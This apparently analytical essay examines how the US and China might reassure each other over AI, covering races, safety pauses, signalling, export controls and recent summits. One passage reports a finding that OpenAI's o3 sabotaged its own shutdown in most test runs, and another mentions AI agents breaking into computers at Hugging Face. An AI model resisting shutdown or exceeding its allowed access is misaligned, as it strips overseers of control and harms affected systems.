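Open models trail closed ones by four months and by 8 points, but these measures are inconsistent, because at 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. A three-month halt would therefore use up 75 per cent of the gap measured in months, but only 44 per cent of the gap measured in points.

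The table probably overstates the loss, because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. They also copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training data a few months later, when it is cheaper. If American models stopped improving, Chinese companies would gradually have less to copy.

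ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones. That should give them a lead of about 13 months, half of which the Chinese laboratories recover through distillation. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If so, American laboratories that permanently gave up half their compute would lose about as much ground as they would in a complete three-month halt. The evidence behind the estimate is thin, but the estimate suggests that a partial slowdown would lose less ground than one might expect.

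Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the US advantage over China in compute at about nine to one and thinks this advantage matters more than a few months of research. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, it could make up a three-month loss in a little over three months.

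But the gap hasn't grown steadily, even though an advantage that large should have widened it. The most likely reason is copying, so the United States could count on catching up only if it also made copying harder. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its compute. Four Chinese laboratories working together would have more compute than a single leading American laboratory.

### How a lead affects risk-taking

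A developer with a comfortable lead can spend more time on safety than a developer in a close race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), where each team chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down but makes disaster less likely if it wins. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe later studied risky technology races between states.

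Suppose each month of extra care removes a twelfth of a system's danger, so 12 months would make it completely safe. Both teams know who is ahead and by how much. The table shows the chance of disaster when each team makes its best choice.

| Lead | If losing is as bad as a disaster | If losing safely is worth half as much as winning safely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 83% |
| 4 months | 67% | 33% |
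| 7 months | 42% | 0% |

In the middle column, a leader that is four months ahead can take only four months of care. If it took five, the laggard could finish first by taking slightly less than one. Taking so little care would almost certainly end in disaster, but a laggard that thinks losing is just as bad has no reason to take more.

In the right-hand column, the same leader can take eight months. The laggard could still overtake it by taking slightly less than four months, but would then have only a one-in-three chance of a safe victory. Losing to a careful leader is worth just as much to the laggard, because that leader has a two-in-three chance of success, which would give the laggard half the value of winning safely itself.

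Reassurance therefore gives the leader more time. If China believed it could tolerate an American success, the United States could delay for longer than its lead without tempting China to gamble. But the leader has to spend that time on safety. A leader that wasted three months of a four-month lead would be in the first row, with a much higher chance of disaster than before.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams may take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close will cut safety to stay ahead. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, includes opposing views on whether speed is dangerous. The political scientist Sarah Kreps worries more about uncertainty than about speed. She thinks a long period of uncertainty makes governments more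 likely to misjudge each other, and that quick, visible progress could be safer. Miles Brundage answers that competition already makes companies cut corners. Companies once held finished models back for many months, but outside testers now often get days or weeks.

Kreps is concerned with war through miscalculation, and Brundage with unsafe systems. A halt would give developers more time to work on safety, but it would also prolong the period Kreps fears. Monitoring could reduce the danger of miscalculation, since her argument assumes that governments can see roughly how far their rivals have got.

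A larger lead may allow the leader to take more care, but it may also frighten the laggard into war. Anthropic has said it hopes democracies will secure a commanding lead by 2028 and avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race" with China. In the race model, such a lead would make the leader more careful, but the model leaves out the possibility that the laggard will attack. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that if spies can steal American work, China will keep pace, and if they can't, China may use force to stop the project.

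### The case for spending part of the lead

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers should slow down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and safety work hasn't kept pace. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He proposes that Anthropic admit outside evaluators at once, that companies in democracies then coordinate their pace, and that governments try to reach agreement with countries such as China.

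Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's main condition, that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead. With a lead of seven to nine months, the United States would need either Chinese cooperation or a larger lead to slow down by a year or two. The race model suggests that Amodei's limit is exact only if China would find an American success as bad as a catastrophe.

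Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", which makes it hard to say when the United States could give up any of it. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks Americans are anxious partly because of claims that have little to do with frontier models. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into computing. If each new worry increases the lead that officials consider safe, they may never think the United States has any to spare.

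*The Manhattan Trap* makes a stronger argument for restraint, because it accepts the assumptions of those who want to race. In its example game, both states get 10 if neither builds superintelligence and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table seems to reverse the last two figures, but the text fits this version.) A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. In the table used for Kydd's game, the threshold was 50 per cent. The difference comes from the payoffs chosen. If holding back alone were worth −7 instead of 0, the threshold would again be 50 per cent.

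Another example in the paper shows why a leader might race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it will build one. A longer lead could reverse that choice. If China had less than a 10 per cent chance of succeeding during an American pause, the United States would be safer waiting.

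### Why China sees a trap

In his essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry soon criticised the essay. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that an editorial in the state-backed newspaper Global Times said the essay's real aim was to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

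In the same newspaper, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who said that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally" regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

State media have their own reasons to say this, but the suspicion is reasonable on Kydd's terms. If a three-month American halt came with export controls that set China back by three months, the lead would stay the same, and even an expansionist United States could easily accept that. The controls make the halt safer for the United States but remove most of what China could have learned from it.

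Parrack's version has a similar weakness. The United States would limit the compute it used for research but keep deploying AI, with perhaps nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and, if needed, its armed forces. This may be a good way to gain time for safety, but a Chinese official who feared American military power would see little sign that the United States was giving any up.

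### When the weaker side holds back

China says it is concentrating on using AI in industry, while American companies try to build systems that match people at any intellectual task. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that some people wonder whether this claim hides a secret programme "in the mountains somewhere". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, thinks China has simply fallen behind, since its developers complain of having too little compute.

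If Remler is right, a Chinese pause would be weak evidence of peaceful intent, just as Soviet economic need made the 1988 cuts less convincing. China could avoid this problem by giving up something it clearly can do, such as copying American models through distillation. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's claim that one Alibaba campaign to copy its models involved 151 million exchanges. If distillation is worth about six months to China, the government would make a real sacrifice by stopping it, and American companies could partly check by monitoring their own traffic. Stopping would be a weaker signal if American defences had already ended most of the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

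Falling further behind might also be dangerous for China, because the United States could exploit a larger lead. How dangerous this would be depends on whether AI could defeat China's nuclear deterrent. James Fearon, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks it probably could not, because a defender can use decoys, move its weapons and keep critical systems off networks. If he is right, China could safely trail for some time, but its leaders would have to believe this to feel safe doing so.

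A state that expects to grow stronger has another reason to act mildly, because it can press its demands later at less risk. This power-shift problem would apply to China if its chip industry caught up, and to the United States if AI let it pull away. Each can therefore suspect the other of acting mildly while it waits to grow stronger.

Haynes and Yoder argue in a 2020 article, *Offsetting Uncertainty*, that a rising state's restraint is easier to believe when that state is also unsure of the stronger one's aims. Suppose an expansionist rising state would give up gains worth 10 by pretending to be peaceful, and would gain 30 if the stronger state then left it alone. It will pretend if it is sure of that response. If it sees only a one-in-four chance, it can expect to gain 7.5 on average, which is less than the 10 it would give up, so it won't pretend. Chinese leaders who expect containment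 whatever they do have little reason to fake restraint to reassure the United States, so if China gave up something valuable anyway, the United States should take it more seriously.

### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to sign limits on AI and break them. They argue that American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme fits that pattern.

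Limits on AI would help China catch up only if China cheated or the limits bound the United States more tightly. Some argue that China wants limits because it is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else. But if both countries stopped completely, the American lead would remain, so China has a reason to distrust such a treaty too.

Dodge and Hochberg also think verification is close to impossible. The same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, and inspectors would see no change. They are right that nobody can yet verify what a data centre computes. But they also want strict controls on chips, which they say could preserve the Western advantage for five to ten years. To enforce those controls, the United States would have to know where the chips are, and an agreement to limit training would require much of the same information.

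They advise developing AI as quickly as possible. Yet they also report that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 test runs when it had not been told to allow shutdown, and they call it "incredibly important" to control the spread of such systems. (A closing note discloses that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of that part of the article.) In the race model, a leader that moves at full speed uses none of its lead for safety, so the lead doesn't protect it from the danger they describe.

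Their objections are strongest against a treaty that depends on Chinese compliance, because if only Americans obeyed it, the United States could lose its whole lead before anyone proved the violation. With a single three-month American halt, the United States would lose about three months at most, whatever China did.

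## What do concessions cost a leader at home?

If the United States halted frontier training for three months, the country would lose part of its lead, and opponents could blame the president for every Chinese advance that followed. Concessions can also put a leader's life at risk, as when Sadat's peace with Israel contributed to his murder. These risks discourage leaders from taking conciliatory steps, but they can also make the steps leaders do take more believable, because a rival sees them accept trouble they could have avoided.

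Voters or colleagues may punish a leader for making a concession at all, or later for breaking the promise that came with it. The second penalty is an audience cost, a term James Fearon applied in 1994 to the punishment leaders suffer when they make a public threat and then back down. In Quek's scheme, audience costs tie a leader's hands, because he suffers them only if he breaks his word. The penalty for an unpopular concession comes even if he keeps it.

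### When unpopularity is good evidence

An unpopular concession shows that a leader badly wants something, but not necessarily peace. For example, a calmer rival might be worth 12 to a leader who seeks security and 20 to an expansionist who plans to exploit it.

| Who objects to the concession | Loss to a security-seeking leader | Loss to an expansionist leader | Who concedes? |
|---|---|---|---|
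| Almost nobody | 2 | 2 | Both |
| Much of the public | 10 | 10 | Both |
| Nearly everybody | 15 | 15 | Only the expansionist |
| Mainly those who want expansion | 10 | 25 | Only the security-seeker |

In the third row, a very unpopular concession should worry the rival. The last row is the reassuring one, which is fairly plausible because an expansionist leader probably depends more on supporters who want expansion. He could reduce his loss by telling them privately that the concession was a trick, if they believed him and kept quiet.

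### Why it may take a hawk

Richard Nixon made his name as an anti-communist, then visited Beijing in 1972, and Americans still say that only Nixon could go to China. Kenneth Schultz's 2005 article *The Politics of Risking Peace* examined the idea formally. Voters know less about a foreign rival than their leader does, so they judge an overture partly by who makes it.

Suppose voters think there is a 40 per cent chance that a deal is safe. A dove would propose it every time if it were safe and eight times in ten if it weren't. A hawk would propose it six times in ten if it were safe and once in ten if it weren't. Voters should then raise their estimate to about 45 per cent if the dove proposes the deal, and to 80 per cent if the hawk does.

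The evidence that hawks are better placed at home to begin a reconciliation was mixed until Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, confirmed the advantage in a series of survey experiments. American election surveys are consistent with this finding, since voters tend to see hawkish politicians as stronger leaders.

### What a dove has to pay

A dove can make peace too, at a higher price. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, model a president who knows whether a rival will honour an arms treaty and a senator who has the deciding vote but doesn't know. If their country devotes a share *m* of its resources to defence and the rival devotes *r*, each politician values the result at

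(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *r*).

The first part is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's share of what the two states are competing for, multiplied by *g*, which is higher for hawks.

Suppose the country devotes 0.40 to defence and the rival 0.25, and a treaty would cut these to 0.35 and 0.10. A dove with a *g* of 1 gets 1.22 without the treaty. He wants to spend less anyway, so he gets 1.23 if he signs and the rival cheats, and he would sign even if he expected cheating. A hawk with a *g* of 2.25 gets 1.98 without the treaty, 2.40 if both sides comply and 1.96 if the rival cheats. The senator can infer that the treaty is safe if the hawk signs it, but not if the dove does.

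A dovish president therefore needs a hawkish defence expert in the Senate to endorse the treaty. That senator can ask for something in return, usually more spending on weapons the treaty doesn't cover. Even if other senators know the president made a deal to get the endorsement, they can still treat it as evidence that the treaty is safe, because the expert would have demanded much more to endorse an unsafe one.

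Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties with Moscow.

| Agreement | President | What he offered for support | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon | A submarine and a bomber he mostly wanted anyway | 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | Defence growth of about 4 per cent, up from 3 | No vote |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush | Very little | Unanimous |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | About $85 billion for nuclear modernisation over ten years | 71–26 |

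In return for supporting the SALT II treaty, Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator, wanted Carter to increase defence spending by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. Carter resisted for months, then announced an increase of about 4 per cent on 12 December 1979. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and he asked the Senate to set the treaty aside. Kreps and colleagues think he had come close to ratification, though Nunn and 18 other senators were still complaining about American military weakness on 17 December.

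Obama promised $80 billion in May 2010 to modernise the nuclear arsenal, and added $4.1 billion after Republican gains in the November elections. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) finds that holding the Senate vote on New START after those elections also made it politically safer for a few moderate Republicans to support the treaty. The total overstates how much more Obama had to spend because he was a dove, since he agreed that the arsenal needed some modernisation.

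Four agreements are too few to isolate the effect of a president's reputation. Carter and Obama faced more doubt about Moscow than Nixon and Bush did, and Obama faced a much more partisan Senate. But the comparison helps explain why a conciliatory president might make a mixed offer. A president who wanted to pause AI training could win over hawks by tightening chip controls or buying more military AI. Each addition would make the pause easier to accept in Washington but less reassuring to Beijing, as with Amodei's proposals. A rival may tolerate some such additions, since Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending Carter and Obama promised.

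### Foreigners find doves easier to believe

A hawkish reputation can help a leader at home but hurt him abroad. In April and May 2021, about 4,600 American adults took part in two survey experiments. The scenario was set in 2027, and a Russian president closed military bases in the Arctic and spoke of finding common ground. Some participants read that he had a reputation for favouring military solutions, and others read that he favoured diplomacy.

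In the first experiment, the United States was the stronger power in the Arctic. When Russia closed one of its seven bases, about 30 per cent of respondents wanted to close American bases in return if the Russian leader was a hawk, and 46 per cent if he was a dove. They were also 31 percentage points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace. When Russia closed five bases, the dove's 16-point lead in support for closing American bases was 12 points, not a statistically significant change. The researchers had expected the larger gesture to narrow the gap.

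In the second, Russia was the stronger power. When Russia closed one of its nine bases, only 18 per cent wanted to reciprocate, and the Russian leader's reputation made no significant difference. When it closed seven, which left the United States stronger, support for reciprocating rose to 44 per cent.

China is the weaker side in AI, so the second experiment is the closer comparison for an American concession. If Chinese officials think like these respondents, a halt that leaves the United States well ahead will draw little response, even from officials who believe it is sincere. That assumption is very uncertain, because the respondents were ordinary Americans judging an imaginary Russian, and their answers had no consequences.

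### Do audiences punish a broken promise of peace?

Jack Levy and his co-authors reasoned in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* that if voters value consistency, they should punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. Their 2015 survey experiment found that Americans did disapprove more of such a president, and Quek found something similar in 2017. But Takei and Paolino repeated the Levy experiment in 2023 and did not find the effect. China therefore cannot be sure that fear of voters would make an American president keep such a promise.

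Foreign audiences may be better than domestic ones at holding leaders to their commitments. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up. Half also read that the build-up broke the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All then rated how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments.

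Learning of the broken commitment lowered China's rating by 0.40 on a four-point scale. The share of respondents who expected to believe its future commitments fell by 18 percentage points. Japan's rating fell by only 0.16 and the share by 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Respondents still wanted to cooperate with both countries on shared problems.

The gap between China and Japan weakens the case that concern for its reputation will make the United States keep its promises. If people generally forgive their allies, the countries whose good opinion the United States needs most would be the most willing to excuse it for breaking a promise to China. China would be angrier, but it has less cooperation to withdraw.

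### What an American president would pay

President Trump has made restraint harder for himself by speaking publicly against limits on AI. During Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. In November, according to Interfax-Ukraine, he told an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation and would not allow anything to control or hold back the technology. He added that some parts of the technology were bad and needed careful management.

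Critics could quote those words against him if he later agreed to a cap on training, so a cap would be better evidence coming from him than from a president who had always wanted one. He may also have some of Nixon's advantage, since few of his supporters would suspect him of going soft on American technology. But China might instead suspect a trick, as the Arctic respondents did with the Russian hawk.

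A formal treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Trump could avoid that with an executive agreement, but the next president could easily drop it. Congress is not opposed to regulating AI as such. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Helping China is much less popular in Congress. That October the Senate passed a defence bill with a measure that would have made chip companies serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lobbied against the measure, and the final bill left it out.

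The chip dispute shows that the political damage from a concession depends heavily on which concession a leader makes. If a president loosened export controls on chips, he would anger many in Congress but please Nvidia, whose chief executive was at the 2026 summits in Beijing and Washington. China could reasonably wonder whether he was reassuring a rival or helping an American company. If he ordered a pause in training, AI developers would lose revenue and chip companies might lose orders, so fewer powerful people would support the decision.

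The general public might object to a pause less than the industry would. In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults in spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. In a Chicago Council survey of about 2,100 adults that July, 53 per cent favoured "friendly cooperation and engagement" with China, up from 40 per cent a year earlier.

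Neither question asked people to accept a smaller American lead, so the polls probably understate the opposition to a real concession. But if the polls are roughly right, a safety pause would win votes. Even an expansionist president would then have a reason to order one, so China would learn less from it.

Polls may also be a poor guide to what a president must give up at home to make a concession. A few senators determined what Obama had to give up for New START. Shortly before the Senate vote, a Pew survey found that most Americans supported the treaty, but 83 per cent had heard little or nothing about it.

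Concessions may do a president more political damage as the American lead grows. *Hawks Become Us* draws on five surveys in the United States, China and Russia to argue that people become more willing to rely on force when they feel their country is stronger, even if they started out dovish. A president who tells voters they are winning the AI race may make it harder to win their support for a later concession. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts already expected changing politics in Washington to strain the improving relations with China.

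### What constrains a Chinese leader?

Xi faces no competitive election, but an autocrat's colleagues can still remove him. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that this threat lets most kinds of autocracy generate audience costs as high as a democracy's. Xi may be freer than most autocrats because he ended the presidential term limit in 2018 and has purged many senior officers, leaving fewer colleagues in a position to object. An AI concession might carry less political risk for him than it would have for his predecessors, which would make it weaker evidence of his intentions.

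Nationalism constrains China's leaders, but the party can partly control that constraint. Experiments by Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found that Chinese citizens disapproved less of a retreat in a territorial dispute when the government justified it, for example by appealing to China's peaceful character. Censors can also limit criticism. *The Impact of Political Apologies on Public Opinion*, which used surveys in Japan and the United States, found that an apology raised approval in the country receiving it but risked a backlash at home from nationalists and from people who did not see the other country as an important partner. If Chinese opinion works similarly, a concession to the United States would be harder to defend than the same concession to a friendly country.

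The security services probably matter more for inspections. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security. An official who let Americans examine a data centre would be at personal risk if relations later soured, and the ministries that guard secrets would have good reasons to refuse. If Xi overruled them, he would use up political capital as well as give up secrecy.

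Some concessions would conflict with China's industrial policy much more than others. In August 2025 the Chinese government set a goal of 70 per cent adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. A cap on training the largest models would interfere with that plan less than a limit on using AI in factories would. The cap, which is the concession Americans want most, may therefore be one of the less politically damaging ones for Xi, at least while Chinese developers can improve smaller models.

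### Can a rival read these costs?

A leader's loss of support at home reassures a rival only if the rival notices it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 American adults about an imaginary country that was considering a threat against an American military base. When its leader made the threat and then did nothing, respondents were 28.6 percentage points less likely to think his own people would approve of him than when he made no threat.

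The drop was 27 points for a democracy and 30 points for a dictatorship, and the difference was not statistically significant. Before respondents knew the outcome, a threat also raised their estimate of the chance of an attack by about the same amount whether it came from a dictator or a democratic leader. If this carries over to promises, Americans may find Xi's promises somewhat more credible when he publicly commits himself to them.

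But the experiment concerned threats, and nobody asked respondents to judge how much a concession had hurt a leader. It shows that Americans expect dictators to suffer for empty threats, but not that they can estimate the penalty in a particular country. Takei and colleagues note that Khrushchev seems to have paid little attention to American domestic politics during the Cuban missile crisis, although Kennedy had committed himself on television.

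American arguments over AI are public, so Chinese officials can follow the Senate votes and the industry's complaints. But if Xi overruled his security ministry to admit inspectors, the party would probably hide the quarrel, and American officials would see the inspectors arrive without learning how much it had hurt him politically to let them in.

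## Have the United States and China reassured each other on AI?

American and Chinese officials or leaders have discussed AI at five main meetings since 2024. An expansionist government could have accepted everything the two sides agreed to without giving up anything it wanted. Over the same period, both governments restricted exports that the other needs to build AI systems.

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | Who reported it | Can a rival check it? | Cost so far |
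|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond meeting | Both | Nothing to check | Officials' time |
| Lima, November 2024 | People should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Both | No | Very little |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To open a government dialogue on AI | Both | Yes, by whether talks happen | Very little |
| Washington, September 2026 | To set up a channel for AI incidents | Both | Only once someone uses it | Very little |
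| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People should take part in major military decisions | Only the United States | No | Nothing visible |

### From Geneva to Beijing

President Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023 and authorised the AI talks held in Geneva the following May. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao calls the Geneva talks a cautious but meaningful step because they made AI a regular subject for the two governments.

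In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, a much broader promise than the one Sun describes. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in those systems is unrealistic, so the two countries may already understand the agreement differently.

The promise required little sacrifice. The United States had made a similar commitment with Britain and France in 2022, and even a leader who plans aggression does not want a machine to start a nuclear war. The promise may even be harder for a frightened state to keep than for an aggressive one, because a government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders has some reason to automate retaliation. China has more cause for that fear than the United States because its arsenal is smaller.

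Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but found it uninterested. The administration became interested in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open a government dialogue on AI.

### A channel for accidents

The first session took place in September. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held it during their eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials who bargain over tariffs and chips were therefore also handling AI safety, so the argument over export controls from the Geneva talks was likely to come up again.

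Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. It also reports a White House claim that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's state news agency was still using "artificial intelligence" in November.

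Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that for the channel to work, each country would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share with each other. He thought one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face.

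A warning could be much more convincing than the agreement to create the channel. Suppose an American AI agent shuts down a Chinese hospital's network. The United States would call this an accident whether or not it had ordered the attack, so a message sent after China finds the damage would not help China tell which was true. But an attacker would not warn China beforehand and supply the information needed to stop the agent, because the attack would fail, so China would have reason to believe the United States if it did both. American officials could give such a warning only if the company told them in time, which is why Triolo's first condition matters so much.

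China's record with existing hotlines is discouraging. Freeman (2025) writes in *Toward A ‘Reassurance Spiral’ in US-China Relations*, a Toda Peace Institute policy brief, that China has often cut off or declined to use military hotlines during crises, especially over Taiwan. Triolo thinks the AI channel could survive periods of tension if both sides trusted it to protect sensitive information. The channel's details were still unsettled on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

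### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account contained only Xi's general call for AI safety and human control.

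Bessent described the agreement in two ways in the interview, which The Straits Times carried. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. An autonomous drone that picks its own target during a battle would break the first rule, but not necessarily the second.

Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Even a precise rule would be difficult to check. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is still involved in the decision, and a foreign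 observer couldn't tell him from one who thinks each recommendation over.

Even an expansionist leader would want to control his own army, so he could readily make this promise. Bessent added that it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. Earlier, both governments had refused to sign a declaration on military AI at the summit in Spain. That refusal is consistent with the later agreement if both were willing to state the principle but not to accept a text that others could hold them to.

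### The chip rule of the same week

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced American computing power in other countries. It scheduled the rule to take effect on the day of the meeting. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company based in China more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, with exceptions for American companies.

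The rule could deprive China of a substantial share of its AI compute. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that computing rented abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. In ChinaTalk's estimate of the American lead, each halving of compute sets a country's laboratories back by a little over three months. At that rate, losing a quarter of its compute would set China back by about six weeks, and losing a third by nearly two months. The training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November is also six weeks long, so a Chinese official could reasonably think that American policy had taken back whatever time the delay gave China.

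The actual loss should be smaller, because the United States may grant some licences and a Chinese company can still rent small amounts of computing at many unconnected sites.

Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Bessent had announced the AI dialogue with China six days before the rule came out. A Chinese official therefore can't easily attribute the friendly offer to one faction in Washington and the restriction to another.

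Some Chinese observers still blamed American politics. Chen Hong of East China Normal University said in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* that domestic pressure and struggles between departments were driving American policy. National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access* reports that three Republican committee chairmen pressed for further action on 12 November, asking for four chip measures in the annual defence bill. If Chen is right, the rule is weaker evidence of American aims, but the same pressures could also undo an American promise to China.

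The rule is only weak evidence that the United States is expansionist, because a security-seeking government that feared Chinese military AI might have issued it too. It is stronger evidence that the administration currently values its lead more than China's trust.

### Did earlier chip sales reassure China?

The United States had loosened its chip controls before it tightened them. In April 2025 it restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, and that summer it allowed them again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200, and the American government would receive 25 per cent.

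The H200 decision is the closest the United States has come to a unilateral step that an expansionist state would refuse, because each chip sold makes China somewhat more capable. But the H200 was already a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, and the government could stop issuing licences at any time. The payments would also have given an expansionist United States a reason to allow the sales.

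China did not treat the sales as much of a concession. Chinese regulators had discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in November 2026 Bessent told CNBC that China had placed few orders for the H200 because it was building up its own chip industry. A government that expects its rival to cut off supplies again has good reason not to depend on them, and the new rule will have strengthened that expectation.

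### China's own restrictions

China has also put pressure on the United States. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. Some of the controls applied to foreign products that contained small amounts of Chinese material. Exporters would need case-by-case approval for uses such as making advanced chips and developing AI that could have military applications.

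China said it was protecting its national security, a reason the United States also gives for its chip controls, and responding to new American restrictions. After Trump and Xi met in Busan later that month, China suspended the October controls for a year and the United States suspended one of its export rules. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two governments have extended the truce to 10 January 2027.

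The suspension eased a real threat to American industry, so it was more meaningful than a statement. However, China got something in return and could restore the controls quickly. An expansionist government would have accepted the same exchange, because it would have kept control of the supply and could have used that control later.

China also threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with the chip rule of November 2026, according to a commerce ministry statement quoted in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents. But the two governments have published no promise by Trump to stop tightening chip controls, so Americans can deny that he broke one. Vague agreements may be easy to reach, but they let each side accuse the other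 of cheating.

Xi still received Trump two days after the threat, and met him at the airport. Ng writes that Xi had not greeted any other foreign leader this way since taking power in 2012. The gesture showed that Xi wanted to protect the relationship, but an expansionist China that needed time to build its own chips would also want to protect it.

### How much should trust have changed?

Suppose a Chinese official began with 20 per cent trust in the United States. He thought a security-seeking American government had a 95 per cent chance of taking part in each of the five meetings and accepting the result, and an expansionist one a 90 per cent chance. Together, the five meetings should have raised his trust to about 25 per cent. The increase should be smaller in practice, because a government that agrees to one meeting is likely to agree to the next whatever its aims.

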